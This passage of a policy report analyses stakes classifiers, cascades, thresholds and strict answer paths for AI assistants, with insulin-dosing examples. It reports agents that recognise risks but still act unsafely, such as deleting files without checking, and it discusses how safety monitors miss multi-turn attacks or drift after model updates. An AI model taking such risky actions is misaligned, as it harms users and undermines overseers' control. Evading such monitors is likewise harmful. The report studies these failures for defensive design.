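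A classifier with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates that a service needs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes messages, and the best language model caught 55%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the same point about agents, citing a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make the agent succeed less often.

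The test was also easier than real traffic because GPT-4o scored the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and the researchers left out scores of 4 to 7. The poison ivy rash and the small-claims deadline might well have scored in that range. On a small sample, pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-4o 87% of the time, so the labels are reasonable but the concept of high stakes is fuzzy. A regulator's narrower definition, such as whether the answer states a dose the user could follow, should make both labelling and detection easier.

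Single words caused some errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved its performance, and with enough of them it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that with only 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than using equal numbers of each. A developer who has seen only a few examples of a rare kind of query, such as one with confused glucose units, could therefore still start training a probe to spot it.

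### Requiring more than one clue

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* presents a method meant to stop single words from triggering a probe. The method averages the probe's scores over sliding windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores, so one alarming word is rarely enough to trigger the probe. Training also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations. On conversations about biological weapons, the method caught about 36% more harmful cases than strong earlier probes at a 1% false alarm rate.

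The gains were much smaller on the six high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false alarm rates, the method improved on the closest earlier probe by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, and the best older design sometimes slightly outperformed it. The paper attributes this to looser definitions and shorter texts, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 in the weapons data. A question to a chat assistant about a dose may be barely longer than one window, so the probe has little chance to find repeated evidence.

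### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier check

A probe takes less compute than a language model but is usually less accurate, so a developer can combine them in a cascade, running the probe on every message and the language model only on doubtful ones. McKenzie and colleagues ranked messages by probe score, sent a chosen share from the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, the cascade matched that model's own accuracy while using it on only 40% of messages.

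Choosing the middle of the ranking works when half the messages are high-stakes, as in the researchers' tests. In the running example, only one query in 100 is high-stakes, so the middle would be almost all limericks and recipes. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this rule for a real system.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google cascade that uses a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes messages that score below a fixed lower threshold, flags those that score above a fixed upper one, and has a language model decide the rest. The cascade used the language model on less than 10% of messages and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

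*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a cascade built to catch requests for help with weapons, such as biological and chemical ones. An early version passed about 10% of traffic to its second stage. The final version, which uses a probe as the first stage, needed 40 times less compute than running one large classifier on all traffic, and it flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. That rate is good for very rare requests, but a stakes classifier has to flag far more. If it flagged queries at the same rate, or 500 of the assistant's million a day, it would miss at least 95% of the high-stakes ones.

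### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a stakes classifier misses 5% of high-stakes queries and wrongly flags 2% of the others, which is much better than the probe's results on unfamiliar data. The table shows one day's traffic.

| | High-stakes queries | Ordinary queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

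Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flags, about a third, are correct. The classifier rarely flags an ordinary query by mistake, but ordinary queries outnumber high-stakes ones 99 to 1, so these mistakes make up most of the flags.

As the target gets rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in a million, contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier with the same error rates would catch 475 of those 500 but raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

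Whether 19,800 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what a flag does. They are a minor nuisance if a flag delays the answer by two seconds, but a serious failure of the service if it blocks the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched users to a less capable model when a classifier flagged a biology query, which affected people asking about symptoms or lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an update had cut these switches by about 85%.

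False alarms can also lead a company to remove a classifier from its product. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that a router would send conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model. Some users reacted strongly to being switched, and OpenAI's Nick Turley replied, in a statement reposted by the blogger Willison, that the switch was temporary and applied message by message. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users, who preferred the standard chat, and this also ended the distress routing for them. A standard should therefore require companies to keep the stakes classifier even if they drop other features that share its machinery.

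### Setting the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to trigger a flag. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Suppose the score is *p*, the probability that the query is high-stakes. Flagging costs less on average than not flagging when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

The threshold is therefore the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

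In the running example, a missed high-stakes query takes the ordinary path. If that path fails 2.8% of the time and one failure in 100 causes serious harm, about one miss in 3,600 leads to serious harm. A regulator might consider one serious harm as bad as sending 360,000 queries down the strict path needlessly. A miss would then be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the classifier should flag any query whose probability of being high-stakes is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Since 1% of all queries are high-stakes, it should flag any query that seems even slightly more likely than average to be high-stakes.

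This rule needs true probabilities, which raw scores often aren't. A probe trained on equal numbers of high- and low-stakes messages may give a score of 0.5 to a message that could be either. In traffic with 99 ordinary queries for each high-stakes one, such a message has about a 1% chance of being high-stakes. A developer who left the threshold at a score of 0.01 would flag many harmless messages.

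Developers can avoid this problem by trying many thresholds on labelled examples and comparing the total weighted error at each. Kramár and colleagues did this, and weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate because real attacks are very rare. Even with these weights, if 1% of queries were high-stakes, one miss would count about ten times as much as one false alarm, because a percentage point of false alarms would involve 99 times as many queries as a percentage point of misses.

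### How low the miss rate has to be

The threshold with the lowest total cost may still break the high-stakes failure limit of 0.027%. High-stakes queries fail on both paths, so their overall failure rate is

(1 − miss rate) × strict-path failure rate + miss rate × ordinary-path failure rate

Setting this equal to the limit and solving for the miss rate gives

highest miss rate = (limit − strict-path failure rate) ÷ (ordinary-path failure rate − strict-path failure rate)

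Suppose the strict path never fails and the ordinary path fails at its own limit of 2.8%. The highest allowable miss rate is then 0.027 ÷ 2.8, or about 1%, which allows 100 missed queries a day. If the strict path fails 0.02% of the time, the highest allowable miss rate falls to about 0.25%. A classifier that misses 5% can't meet the limit however good the strict path is, because the misses alone produce a failure rate of 0.14%. At that rate, the assistant would cause about 51 serious harms a year instead of the 10 that the regulator tolerates.

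The table turns the question around and shows how often the ordinary path may fail on the high-stakes queries it receives by mistake.

| Miss rate | Ordinary-path limit if the strict path never fails | Ordinary-path limit if the strict path fails 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (the best probe at a 1% false alarm rate) | 0.047% | 0.040% |
| 5% | 0.54% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 17% |

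With the best probe from McKenzie and colleagues, the ordinary path would have to be almost as reliable as the high-stakes limit requires, so having two paths would achieve little. If a probe missed 5% of high-stakes queries, the ordinary path would have to be about five times as reliable as limericks require.

Suppose a probe passes 99.5% of high-stakes queries and 20% of ordinary ones to a language model, which then flags 99.5% of the high-stakes queries it receives and 5% of the ordinary ones. This cascade could in principle miss only about 1% of high-stakes queries, and half the queries it flagged would be high-stakes. But the language model would have to process about 208,000 queries a day, and both stages would have to be extremely good, because the cascade misses any high-stakes query that either stage misses.

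Published results fall well short of a 1% miss rate. Kramár and colleagues compared 16 classifiers, including three large language models, and every one missed at least 8% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. They had set thresholds to keep false alarms low. Such requests also closely resemble legitimate security work, so questions about insulin may be easier to spot. Even so, a developer who claims a 1% miss rate for every kind of high-stakes query should have to prove it.

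That proof is difficult to get from live traffic. At a 1% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate, only about one unflagged query in 9,700 is high-stakes, so a reviewer who reads unflagged queries at random may go days without finding a miss. Testing the classifier on queries that clinicians have already labelled is more efficient. If it flags every query in a random sample of 299 high-stakes ones, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. The reviewer can also concentrate on live queries that scored just under the threshold, but this won't reveal the misses that scored lowest.

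The queries that the classifier misses aren't a random sample of high-stakes queries, because a message that is hard to classify may also be hard to answer safely. One example is "What do people usually do?" when the user is asking about a dose. The tester should therefore measure the ordinary path's failure rate on the missed queries.

### When the main model changes

A probe is built for one particular model, and its error rate can change when that model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For an assistant that receives about a million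 harmless prompts a day, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 a day to about 150,000.

AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an update can shift them all upwards without affecting it. A developer who checked only AUROC would conclude that the probe still worked.

Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to its target, without any new labels. But harmless prompts can't show whether the miss rate has changed. To check that, the developer also needs stored high-stakes queries with reliable labels, and should rerun them before every update reaches users.

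### What the text doesn't show

A question about the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller could come from a nursing student revising for an exam, a parent about to give the drug to a feverish child, or someone planning an overdose. All three could use exactly the same words, and no classifier given only those words can distinguish them.

The stakes of a query also depend on how the answer will be used. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes missed many high-stakes cases in the dataset about software tools, partly because the stakes depended on where the system ran. Looking up a share price is routine, but it becomes high-stakes if a trading service uses the price. A developer usually knows this before release and can give the classifier this information or put the whole function in the high tier.

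Hidden stakes also distort the measured miss rate. Testers label queries by reading them, so a query that looks ordinary to the classifier may look ordinary to the tester too. If 2% of the queries on which someone's safety depends show no sign of the stakes, the true miss rate can't be below 2%, even if the measured rate is lower. This is a strong reason to make the ordinary path fairly safe on medical questions rather than rely on the classifier alone.

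Sometimes the missing information is in an earlier message. The man on basal insulin gave his dose and readings before he asked what people usually do, so a classifier that reads the whole conversation might recognise the stakes. Long conversations are still harder to classify. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of short attacks but 26% of those that developed over several turns. Length alone can make a badly designed probe fail. One trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks inside very long ones, because the harmless text outweighed the request.

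The sign that a query is high-stakes may be in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many such cases the system still gets wrong. The notes cover only these two dangers, and no similar notes would tell the assistant that a user takes insulin.

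### Asking the user

The assistant could ask the user a question such as "Are you going to take this dose yourself?" The user can settle this in a few seconds, while a classifier can only infer it. Bean and colleagues found that users often leave out information the model needs, so asking could also improve the answer.

If the assistant questioned everyone the classifier flagged, though, it would interrupt 19,800 ordinary queries a day. Some users would give up, and others would learn to click through without reading. A question makes more sense as the second stage of a cascade, asked only when a query scores between the two thresholds and the reply would change how the assistant handles it. This doesn't help with high-stakes queries that the classifier confidently misses, because the assistant wouldn't ask about them.

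Asking users about the stakes of a query also collects sensitive information. To find out whether a dose question is high-stakes, the assistant only needs to know whether somebody is about to act on the answer, not the user's name, age or full medical history. Storing the user's reply would save them from repeating it, but would also create a health record that could leak or be used for other purposes. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities or emotional states could make manipulation and surveillance easier. A standard could limit the assistant to the narrowest question that decides the tier, and require it to delete the user's reply when the conversation ends unless the user chooses otherwise.

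Users may refuse to answer, and some will lie to avoid the safeguards. If a user doesn't answer, the assistant should assume that someone will act on what it says. It should give urgent advice, such as what to do after an insulin overdose, without waiting for a reply.

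## Applying stricter rules once a query is flagged

In the running example, the stakes classifier flags 29,300 queries a day, of which 9,500 are high-stakes. The strict path has to make the answers to those 9,500 much safer without spoiling the service for the other 19,800. It can use a stronger model, check the answer before the user sees it, decline to answer, bring in a person, limit who gets an answer, or stop an agent before it acts. A developer would probably combine several of these.

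### A stronger model or longer reasoning

A developer can send flagged queries to a larger model, or let the same model reason for longer before it answers. The classifier flags 2.9% of traffic, so if each flagged query takes ten times as much compute, the assistant's total compute rises by about 26%. Users whose queries are flagged also wait longer. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations about acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick in its tests.

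The stronger model may still not be good enough for flagged queries. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, got 23.4% of the questions wrong. The published results imply an error rate of about 41% for Qwen3-4B, which is an eighth of the size and answers at once. Newer models do better, but a developer still has to measure the strict path's failure rate.

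### Routing to an error budget

Joshi and colleagues mainly study how to decide which queries should get the more expensive model. The developer first sets an error budget, which is the highest share of answers that may be wrong, such as 30%. The aim is to stay within that budget while switching models as rarely as possible.

The developer then uses questions with known answers to train a score that estimates how much switching would help:

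score = chance that the small model is wrong − chance that the large model is wrong

If the two models have a 40% and a 10% chance of being wrong, the score is 0.3. If both have a 50% chance, the score is zero, because switching would waste compute even though the question is hard.

The next step needs calibration data, a separate set of questions with known answers. The developer runs both models on them and tries every possible threshold. Questions that score at or above the threshold get the large model's answer, and the rest get the small model's. A threshold is acceptable if

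(errors + 1) ÷ (calibration questions + 1) ≤ error budget

The extra error allows for the next question, whose answer isn't known yet. The developer picks the highest acceptable threshold, which sends the fewest questions to the large model. The system then scores each new question and sends it to the large model if the score reaches the threshold.

Joshi and colleagues trained the score on 5,000 questions, calibrated it on another 5,000 and tested it on 2,032, and they repeated this 20 times. They compared the score with random mixing, which sends questions to the large model at random, just often enough to meet the same budget. Both methods met the budget on average.

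| Error budget | Sent to the large model by score | Sent to the large model at random | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% | 12% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% | 19% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% | 18% |

Random mixing is easy to beat because it does not depend on the question. The score also uses internal activations from both models, so a service would have to run part of the large model even on questions the small one answers.

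These budgets are roughly 1,000 times as large as the high-stakes limit of 0.027%. To calibrate to that limit, a developer would need at least 3,649 labelled high-stakes queries with no errors. The test described earlier needs 10,933 queries, about three times as many, because it gives 95% confidence about one particular system, while the calibration guarantee concerns average performance over many possible calibration sets. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept the calibration as a substitute for the test. The high-stakes tier also needs its own budget, because under a shared one the assistant could offset wrong doses with good answers to low-stakes queries.

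### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee is strongest when the fallback can't cause the kind of error that the budget limits. In Joshi and colleagues' chest X-ray example, the fallback is to order more tests, which may waste time and money but never counts as a serious error on their scale. The original decision rule made serious errors in 4% of cases. To meet a budget of 2%, the method switched 6% of cases to more tests. The average loss, a measure of how bad the decisions were, rose from 0.53 to 0.63. It would have been 3.42 if every patient had had more tests.

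With such a fallback, the method assumes only that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration data. A large language model can be wrong, so using one as the fallback also requires that the queries be independent of each other and that the score reflect a real average benefit from switching. Even then, the error rate may slightly exceed the budget, by an amount that shrinks as the calibration data grow. Joshi and colleagues did not verify these extra assumptions for MMLU-Pro.

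A change in the data can void the guarantee even if the models stay the same. Suppose a developer calibrated the system when 1% of high-stakes queries mixed up units of blood glucose, and the assistant failed on 1% of those. The assistant then launches in a country that uses the other unit, and the share of mixed-up queries rises to 10%. At the same failure rate, these failures alone affect 0.1% of high-stakes queries, almost four times the limit. The developer would have to notice the change and calibrate again.

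*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a harder case, in which a hospital updates its own model every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. Each update can change both the answers and the model's confidence in them, so an earlier calibration no longer applies.

The method withholds answers whose confidence is too low, and keeps testing 15 confidence thresholds while the system runs. Each threshold has a running total that starts at 1. The total rises a little when an answer that meets the threshold passes the check, and falls sharply when one fails. With a 5% budget and one possible setting, a pass multiplies the total by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525, so one failure cancels about 26 passes.

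If a threshold breaks the budget, its total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A total of 20 is therefore good evidence that the threshold is safe, and reaching it takes 122 passes in a row. The actual method requires a higher total because it tests 15 thresholds at once. It uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified, and releases nothing until one does. At a limit of 0.027%, reaching 20 would take about 21,900 passes in a row, or just over two days of the assistant's high-stakes traffic.

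Khosravi and Huo report that, of ten methods, only theirs kept its guarantee in every test without refusing to answer altogether. The guarantee depends on the safe threshold not moving too far between recalibrations. It also covers only what the automatic check can detect, so an answer of 22 units for the man who has been waking up shaky would probably get through.

### Checking the answer independently

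A second model can check an answer before the user sees it, and it does this better when it has its own information. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for an agent that diagnoses patients in several steps. A judge model reads the relevant clinical guidelines and rates how well each step follows them. The system combines the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is right. If the result is uncertain, the system looks up more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with alternatives.

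In one example, the agent diagnoses acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The probability drops to 0.5 when the physical examination doesn't fit the guidelines, then recovers after the laboratory results and a CT scan. Without the guidelines, the judge's ratings no longer reliably separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. Using the full checker to choose the best of several answers raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%, but this requires several complete attempts at each case and still leaves more than a fifth of diagnoses wrong.

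Suppose the insulin assistant's stronger model fails on 0.1% of high-stakes queries. A checker that catches 80% of these failures reduces the rate to 0.02%, which is below the limit. If the checker shares the model's gaps in knowledge and catches only half, the rate is 0.05%, which is above the limit. A checker that rejects 3% of good answers would also put the assistant over the 2.7% limit on needless refusals if the assistant refuses to reply whenever an answer is rejected.

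### Declining to answer

An assistant can also decline to answer when it isn't confident enough. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests a method that needs only prompts. The model first lists the facts it would need to answer a question, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average reaches a threshold, the model answers from the facts it accepted. Otherwise it declines. The method takes three model calls instead of one.

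Şenol tested the method on 11 models using 817 multiple-choice questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The table shows average results, with wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model must answer) | 100% | 13.1% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.80 | 93.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.90 | 87.6% | 8.9% |

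At the strictest threshold, the models declined about 123 questions per 1,000. When they had to answer those questions, they got roughly 85 right and 38 wrong, so the method lost more than two correct answers for each wrong one it prevented. If all 85 counted as needless refusals, the rate would be about three times the 2.7% limit. A model's own confidence rating is also little help when the model is sure of something false, and the gain was smaller for some strong models. GPT-5.5's wrong answers fell from 10.5% to 8.7%, while DeepSeek Flash's fell from 17.7% to 8.0%.

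Even at the 0.90 threshold, the models gave a wrong answer to 8.9% of questions and no answer to 12.3%, so about 42% of the questions they didn't answer correctly got a wrong answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of questions answered correctly. But a developer who chooses a strict-path model by accuracy alone may end up with one that guesses when it should decline.

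### Referring the user to a person

Having clinicians spend five minutes on every flagged query would take about 2,440 hours a day, or 305 people working eight-hour shifts. Referral to clinicians is affordable only as a last step. If the other safeguards left 1% of flagged queries unresolved, three clinicians could handle them. An assistant can instead tell the user to call a pharmacist or an emergency number, which costs the developer almost nothing, but some users won't call.

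A referral can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with alerts to parents when a child might be in serious danger. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes. Other conversations lasted 30 minutes or an hour.

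The test shows that parents can't rely on the alerts, but it doesn't show where the process failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, or a later step may have prevented an alert. A standard should require the developer to test the whole process, up to when a person receives the alert.

### Limiting access and pausing agents

A developer can reserve some answers for users whose identity or profession it has checked. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, an industry report, lists access control as one class of safeguard for advanced models. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for software developers, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme affects what security tools built on the company's models can do.

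Verified access suits cybersecurity questions better than insulin questions. The same cybersecurity request may come from a defender or an attacker, and knowing who sent it helps to tell them apart. Most people who ask about insulin have a legitimate reason, and many have no professional licence. An assistant could give verified clinicians more detailed dosing information, but patients would still need a safe answer. Verification also requires the developer to store identity documents, and a clinician may lend an account to someone else.

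For agents, the strict path can pause before an action that is hard to undo, such as paying the $900 invoice, so that a person or a second model can review it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to separate the reviewer from the agent. The study used 328 scenarios in which agents had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when the researchers described the scenarios in general terms, but acted safely in fewer than 26% of cases when they were the agents in those scenarios.

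The researchers then had a second copy of the model review each proposed action, using a general description of what the agent was about to do. If the reviewer objected, the agent had to propose another action, up to a set number of attempts. Across eight models, the average share of safe outcomes rose from 14% to 69%. Simply telling the agents to be careful raised it to 45%, with almost no overhead.

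Those models date from mid-2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. More capable models at the time did not have a clearly smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it, which is a reason to test newer agents for it. Even with the reviewer, nearly a third of the outcomes were unsafe, so payments and deletions should also have a fixed limit or a delay during which the user can cancel.

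### What OpenAI's routing achieved

OpenAI began using a form of query-level routing in September 2025. The company first gave acute distress as an example of a trigger, but a later statement by Nick Turley, which Willison reposted, described routing for sensitive and emotional topics in general. The Decoder reported that users had identified a separate model variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety".

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that responses that fell short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common in several areas of mental health. But the company had also updated the default model and expanded access to crisis lines. It gave no separate figure for routing. The tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compare two versions of the default model, so they don't measure the effect of routing either.

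OpenAI could measure that effect without withholding help from anyone by running stored messages through both the ordinary and the stricter model and asking clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Several clinicians would have to grade each answer, because those who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI has since made automatic switching less central to ChatGPT. It withdrew the router for users on its free and $5 plans and gave them its fastest model by default, according to The Decoder. *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automatic switching to the slower "Thinking" model as a setting for users on higher plans. OpenAI also added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. A strict path would have to disable that button for flagged queries, or users could skip the extra reasoning.

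### Separate products or one assistant

A company could instead offer a separate health product and apply the strict rules to everything in it. ChatGPT Health is one example, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list Healthcare as a plan alongside Business and Edu. A separate product is easier to regulate because it has a declared purpose, a tester can list its functions, and it doesn't need a classifier to recognise that a dose question is about health. It can also collect information that a general assistant lacks, as UpDoc does when a clinician enters a dosing plan.

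The weakness of a separate health product is that people may keep asking the general assistant. Suppose the health product fails on 0.01% of high-stakes queries, and the general assistant, which has no stricter rules for these queries, fails on 2.8%. To keep the overall failure rate within 0.027%, the company would have to move more than 99% of high-stakes queries to the health product, leaving no more than about 0.6% with the general assistant. A link to the health app is unlikely to move that many.

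A separate product doesn't guarantee good answers either, as the test of ChatGPT Health's crisis banner showed. The two approaches work better together. The general assistant could detect the insulin question and pass it to the health product within the same conversation, along with the earlier messages needed to understand it. A regulator could then examine the health product much as it would a medical device and test the classifier separately. The classifier's misses would still count against the high-stakes limit, but the company would no longer depend on users to choose the right app.

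### Proving that the strict path ran

A developer may have stricter checks for flagged queries but skip them when servers are busy. To make this detectable, a standard could require a log entry for every query, with the classifier's score, the threshold, the version of the model that answered, the checks that ran and the final action. An auditor could then compare the entries with the rules. However, the developer writes the log, so a false entry may look the same as a true one. Logging the text of health questions also creates a privacy risk, which the developer can reduce by keeping the text for only a small random sample of queries.

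An auditor can add independent evidence by sending test queries from ordinary accounts. If the assistant skips the strict path for 1% of flagged queries, 299 random test queries that should trigger it have a 95% chance of including at least one skip. The auditor needs to see which path each query took. Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence. A label that the server attaches to each answer would be stronger evidence, and the auditor could check it against the log. The company must not be able to recognise the auditor's accounts, or it could treat them with special care.

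Cryptography can provide stronger proof. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for services that pass users' requests to models run by other companies. A dishonest service could charge for a specialist model while using a cheaper one, add hidden instructions to the request, or alter the answer.

Before the service starts, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its private routing data, which fixes the data without revealing them. An independent auditor inspects and approves the data. For each request, the service looks for similar examples in the data and may use only the models linked to the closest ones. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the private information behind it, that the approved data allowed the chosen model. A second proof shows that the service kept the user's messages intact and added only approved text.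 The model's provider signs the request it received and the answer it gave, so the service can't swap the answer. The user's software checks everything in about 12 milliseconds.

The two proofs take about 22 and 4 seconds on average, but the service can do most of this work while the model is writing. In tests, the system added 4.08 seconds to an average response time of 28.7 seconds when the service chose a model for every message, and only 0.11 seconds when it chose once per conversation. Query tiers need a choice for every message, because the man on basal insulin began with a textbook question, and a model chosen for that question might not be suitable for his later one about his dose.

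The system would need changes before it could prove that a chat assistant used its strict path. Its proof covers a search through stored examples, so a stakes classifier that works differently, such as a probe, would need another kind of proof. The system also assumes that the routing service and the model provider don't collude, but with most chat assistants, one company runs both and could sign a false record. Yao and colleagues suggest that such a company would need independent evidence, such as secure hardware that can confirm which program ran or a proof of the model's computation.

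Yao and colleagues leave it to the auditor to judge whether the routing rules are good, which the proofs don't cover. If the approved rules sent the insulin question to the ordinary path, the proof would still be valid. The auditor would have to find that mistake by testing the rules on queries whose stakes are already known.

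## Preventing gaming of tier boundaries

In the running example, a product just below the high-stakes line needs about 107 tests, and one just above it needs 10,933. At five minutes an answer, the difference is about 900 hours of a clinician's time, so a developer whose product is near the line has a strong reason to get it into the lower tier. The developer can do this by changing the product so that a wrong output does less harm, for example by making an agent ask before it pays an invoice. The tiers are meant to encourage such changes. Gaming means getting a lower tier without reducing the danger.

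### A step or a slope

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls jumps like this "sharp discontinuities". It told the FDA that requirements should instead rise in proportion to risk, but didn't say how to calculate them.

Each product could get a stakes score from 0 to 100, with the failure limit falling by the same percentage with every point, from 2.8% at 0 to 0.027% at 100. The number of tests then rises by about 4.7% per point. The table compares this slope with a single step at a score of 50.

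| Stakes score | Tests with a step | Tests with a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 107 |
| 25 | 107 | 340 |
| 49 | 107 | 1,033 |
| 50 | 10,933 | 1,082 |
| 75 | 10,933 | 3,439 |
| 100 | 10,933 | 10,933 |

A developer who argues a product down from 50 to 49 saves 10,826 tests under the stepped requirement but only 49 tests under the sloped one. Larger reductions still save many tests under the slope, with a move from 100 to 80 saving about 6,600. The slope also gives every developer a reason to argue for a lower number, including those far from the old boundary, and it loosens the requirement for everything between 50 and 100.

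The main drawback of a 101-value scale is that it's less clear than two tiers. Two reviewers who place a product ten points apart disagree by nearly 60% about how many tests it needs. With two tiers, they would usually agree, because most products aren't close to the line. Reviewers can already struggle to apply two labels consistently, so 101 values would probably cause more disputes. Patients can understand what "high-stakes" means but would learn very little from a score of 63. Some requirements, such as review by an outside body, also can't rise gradually because they either apply or don't.

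A regulator could compromise by using five tiers, with the test counts in the table for scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Crossing a boundary would then roughly triple the number of tests instead of multiplying it by 100. But crossing the top boundary would still add about 7,500 tests, so extra tiers do the least to discourage gaming where the stakes are highest.

### Choosing the right verb

Manufacturers write the intended purpose of their own products. COCIR fears that under the proposed Rule 11, manufacturers would write "inform" instead of "drive", and that two products that do the same thing could end up in different classes.

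Makers could get a lower class by rewording what their software does, but COCIR probably overstates this danger. Under the proposed text, software for a serious condition is in Class IIa whether it informs clinical management or drives it. For a critical condition, changing "drives" to "informs" could lower the class from IIb to IIa. COCIR worries most about makers using such wording to reach Class I, yet it also argues that the proposal leaves no room for Class I. If that is right, there is much less reason for its main worry.

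There is some evidence that makers describe the same product differently to different audiences. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reported on research that found some developers of software-enabled devices advertised AI capabilities that did not appear in the products' 510(k) clearance summaries. Some of this may be salesmanship, and it doesn't show that any product was in the wrong class, but it is a good reason for a regulator to read the advertisements as well as the application.

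### Adding a disclaimer

A developer can also add a warning without changing the answer. Suppose the assistant tells the man on 20 units of insulin that people with readings like his often go up to 22, then adds, "Talk to your doctor before changing your dose." He still has a specific dose he could inject tonight. According to Hall Render, the FDA notes in its discussion paper that such a warning may not make an output less directive.

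A warning could deserve some credit if it changed what users do. The earlier estimate of harm assumed that half of users inject without checking. If a developer proved that a warning reduced that share to 40%, the chance that a failure causes serious harm would fall from 1% to 0.8%. The failure limit would loosen from 0.027% to about 0.034%, and the test would shrink from 10,933 answers to about 8,750. That seems a fair reward for an effective warning, and it is far smaller than the reward for moving to the ordinary tier.

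Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, a developer can't exclude high-risk uses just by forbidding them in its terms of service if the product's presentation, examples or positioning promote them. A ban on recruitment uses, for example, would not be enough if the company's advertisement showed the assistant ranking job applicants. If a developer presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the draft treats high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable, unless the developer consistently excludes them.

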